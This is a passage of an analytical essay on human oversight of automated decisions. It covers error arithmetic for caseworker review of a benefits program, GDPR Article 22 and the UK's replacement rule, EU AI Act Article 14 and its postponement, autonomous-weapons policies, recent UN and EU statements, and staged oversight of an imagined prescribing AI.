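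Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of design measures. Besides having caseworkers decide before they see the program's recommendation, the ministry could adopt several others:

- Software checks whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the dates on a form are consistent.
- Managers plant known errors among the recommendations and see whether reviewers catch them.
- Caseworkers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly decide claims without the program.
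- Nobody reviews a decision if they would benefit from its approval.

Planted errors give an estimate of c. If the ministry plants 50 mistakes in a month and the caseworkers catch 30, c is about 0.6. To estimate f, the ministry could have experienced staff decide a random sample of claims afresh, then check how often the original reviewers had overturned the program when it was right. Airports already test their security staff by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This also keeps the staff alert, since people become worse at spotting things that almost never appear.

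The estimates would be imperfect because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. The ministry would also have to remove any planted mistakes that reviewers missed before they affected a claimant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers might use to judge performance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better. Still, the ministry would learn much more from rough values for c and f than from a statement that a human reviews every decision. If the figures showed that review was adding mistakes, the ministry could change it or restrict it to the kinds of claim where it helps.

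### What error rates leave out

The formula assumes that every claim has a right answer, but whether a claimant had a good excuse for applying late is partly a matter of judgement. If a caseworker accepts an excuse that the program rejected, an auditor may count a reasonable disagreement as an error. The caseworker may have noticed something that the people who wrote the rules overlooked. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) argues that oversight depends partly on this ability to recognise when a situation calls for ethical judgement. Counting overturned decisions does not measure that ability.

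Error rates also don't measure what a claimant may be owed besides a correct decision. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under European law, links such oversight to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. A caseworker can listen to a claimant, explain a refusal and take responsibility for it. If Susienka is right that people facing life-changing decisions are entitled to recognition from another person, making the program more accurate does not remove that entitlement.

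By the formula, having caseworkers review every claim would produce 174 more wrong decisions per 10,000 claims with the newer program. That strengthens the case for letting claimants request a human decision instead of imposing one on all of them.

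## What laws and rules require of the human

European law gives many people something close to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as losing a benefit or a loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.

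An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make a fully automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A ministry will usually need a statute that allows its program to refuse claims without a caseworker, and the claimant's safeguards will then depend on that statute.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said an organization cannot avoid the article by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A ministry caseworker who approves 400 refusals a day after seeing only the program's recommendation probably does not meet this standard.

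Two organisations can also divide a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency explained its method only in outline, and argued that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led a bank to refuse a loan. The Court reasoned that if only the refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have no way to get the score explained, because the bank could not explain it and the agency would not be required to.

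The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that sold fraud scores to the ministry, if caseworkers stopped payments whenever a score was high. But an outsider can't easily tell how strongly a caseworker relies on a score, because a caseworker who studied every file independently would also agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

Article 22 does not rest on a claim that machines cannot be moral agents. The GDPR's preamble mentions errors and discrimination. When the European Commission explained an earlier version of the rule in 1992, it worried that officials may give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and abandon their own responsibility. This worry is mostly about automation bias, but it also assumes that the official is responsible.

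In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would allow automated decisions under certain conditions instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. The proposal would also have let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, favours looser rules and regrets that the member states' draft of May 2026 kept the "right not to be subject" to such decisions. That draft also moved the point about contracts into the preamble, where it has less legal force.

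The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only once the Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

### Human review on request in the United Kingdom

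The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation can make most significant decisions automatically. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

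Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British ministry could automate a decision based on income and rent fairly easily. To automate a decision on a disability claim that includes a medical certificate, it would need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a legal basis for doing so and a substantial public interest in using the data.

Like Article 22, the British rule mainly protects people against bad decisions and lets them challenge those decisions. Review on request can also reduce errors when reviewing every decision would add them. Suppose the program gets 2 per cent of all claims wrong but 20 per cent of contested refusals, because people with good evidence are more likely to object. If caseworkers correct 60 per cent of mistakes and wrongly overturn 3 per cent of correct decisions, then for every 100 contested refusals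 they correct 12 mistakes and add between two and three.

This works only for people who object. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people often do not know that AI is affecting them. The committee calls the law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused". It also objects that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

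### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the machine as well as the decision. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
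- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the ministry's program would normally be one.

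Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since people often follow bad advice even after a warning. Article 14 does not itself require anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch or introduce. It sets stricter rules for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on a camera to a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses a fifth of the false matches, and their mistakes are independent, 4 per cent get past both. The true figure is likely to be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph tend to make the same mistake.

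The stated purpose of Article 14 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not the system is a moral agent. The required oversight varies with the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 14 was due to apply to systems like the ministry's from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force the week before and postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

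In the preamble to the amendment, the Council of the EU and the Parliament cite delays in preparing technical standards. The official standards matter because the authorities will presume that a developer who follows them complies with the act, as *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an overview, explains. Even after the new dates, older systems can remain in use without meeting the duties unless their design changes significantly. The original act gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply.

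Two other changes affect oversight sooner. Organisations must still take measures to help their staff understand AI, but Cuatrecasas notes that staff need not reach a particular level of understanding. The amendment also allows developers and users to process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect bias. An auditor may need such data to check whether a program refuses one ethnic group more often than others.

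### Machines that kill

Claims about agency and responsibility are much more explicit in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention after someone activates them. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on their targets, on where and for how long they operate, and on their use near civilians. It also recommended that people be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

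The ICRC argues partly from the risk of error, since unpredictable weapons endanger civilians and make it harder to obey the laws of war. It also objects on ethical grounds to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. This objection has little to do with how intelligent the weapon is. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and a mine that killed only enemy soldiers would still kill them without anyone deciding to attack those particular people.

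The ICRC's position does not bind states. Governments have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019, its members endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle comes closer to the linking premise than any other rule here, although someone can be accountable for a weapon without approving each attack.

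The members later asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus, so any one country could block the text. The group was to report to a conference in November 2026. A new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it, so none on autonomous weapons can be in force in December 2026.

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It binds only the department and those who work for it. It does not require a human in the loop, and American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term. When missiles are seconds away from a ship, for example, the appropriate judgement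 may be the earlier decision to switch on an automatic defence system.

Most of the directive is about error. Weapons must be tested realistically, and designers must reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive assumes that commanders are responsible for using weapons lawfully, but it does not argue that a machine could never judge whether a use is lawful.

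### Human agency in two recent statements

The United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted to AI, without a vote on 6 October 2026. The resolution's preamble, quoted in the law professor Yuval Shany's *Towards a global AI human rights law* (Institute for Ethics in AI), states that human dignity and human agency should remain central to how people design, use and govern AI. It also supports "meaningful human oversight" and effective remedies. The resolution asks states to deal with the harm AI does to human rights, but it is not legally binding.

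According to La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news report, the resolution also says a human being must "control" every decision involving AI. The report's French verb, *contrôler*, often just means to check. If every such decision needed a prior check, a person would have to approve each email a spam filter removed. A requirement that someone be able to correct the filter would be much easier to meet. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights is due to report on the subject in a year.

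The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers make a narrower recommendation in a joint statement of 16 November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They call for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where AI is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, and would let less risky uses develop faster. Their advice does not bind the Commission. Reversibility is a useful criterion for the benefits program because the ministry can repay a month's benefits it wrongly withheld, but cannot easily undo an eviction.

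The advisers also want to safeguard human agency. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit, asks whose agency they mean. It imagines a housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check a computer's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each. The clerk can move any name but cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants cannot speak to her. An official's power to override a machine may do little for the person the decision affects.

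Neither the preamble as Shany quotes it nor the advisers' summary specifies what "human agency" means. It could mean that people should be able to understand and challenge decisions about themselves, which is important regardless of who or what makes those decisions. It could also mean that a human must make the decisions, which depends on something like the linking premise.

### Oversight that loosens with experience

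A rule can also require human approval only at first. Suppose a health regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

Oversight of the AI would thus shift from having a human in the loop to reviewing decisions after the fact. This is close to Moor's proposal that delegation should depend on tested competence. The shift would depend only on the risk of error, so nobody would have to establish whether the AI understands what acne means to a teenager.

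How much 100 patients can show is a matter of arithmetic. If the AI makes a serious mistake with a share e of patients, and its mistakes are independent, the probability of no serious mistakes among n patients is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

An AI that makes a serious mistake with 2 per cent of patients has about a 13 per cent chance of getting through the first 100 without one. A perfect record for 100 patients is good evidence only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 per cent, since at 3 per cent the chance of such a record is just under 5 per cent. With a perfect record for 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

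These figures assume that the physicians notice every mistake. If they notice only 60 per cent and find none among the first 100 patients, the true rate of mistakes could still be nearly 5 per cent. The evidence also concerns the version of the AI that treated those patients, so a major update would be a reason to return to an earlier stage. Moving to the next stage makes sense only if the reviews have found few enough mistakes, however many patients the AI has treated.

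Acne is a sensible place to try this, because the AI has few options and most mistakes should be easy to correct. The same thresholds would be far too low for a drug if wrong prescriptions by an AI killed one patient in a thousand, because the AI would still have about a 61 per cent chance of reaching the 500th patient without a death.

### Which rules an artificial moral agent would undermine

Suppose engineers built a machine that everyone accepted as a moral agent. The rules would not all be affected in the same way.

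| Rule | Main reason for it | Effect of an artificial moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK rule | Errors, discrimination and the chance to contest a decision | Little, though a machine might be able to hear some appeals |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Risks to health, safety and rights | None until the machine proved reliable |
| ICRC position on weapons | Human responsibility for killing, as well as danger to civilians and the laws of war | The ethical objection would weaken, but the other reasons would remain |
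| UN guiding principle on weapons | Accountability cannot pass to machines | It would lose its stated reason, if accountability means moral responsibility |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Unintended attacks and commanders' legal duties | Little |
| Resolution 63/15 and the advisers' statement | Human rights, safety and human agency | It depends on what human agency means |
| Staged checks on a prescribing AI (imagined example) | Prescribing errors | None |

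The UN principle would be the most open to challenge, but governments could defend it on different grounds. Legal accountability includes being able to punish someone or make them pay compensation, and a machine with no money and no fear of prison might be a moral agent without being accountable in that sense. Governments might also be unwilling to let a commander avoid blame for an attack because a machine had agreed to it.

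Some supporters of the ICRC's position would object to a moral agent that was not human. They might think that people at war owe one another a human decision, just as Susienka thinks that people's obligations to each other make a human judge necessary. This premise is stronger than the linking premise because it excludes even machines that are moral agents.

A machine that was extremely reliable but not a moral agent would have nearly the opposite effect. A regulator could further reduce its checks on a prescribing AI, and the case for close oversight under Article 14 would weaken as the risk fell. The ICRC's ethical objection would not weaken, because a weapon that never hit the wrong person would still kill without a human decision.
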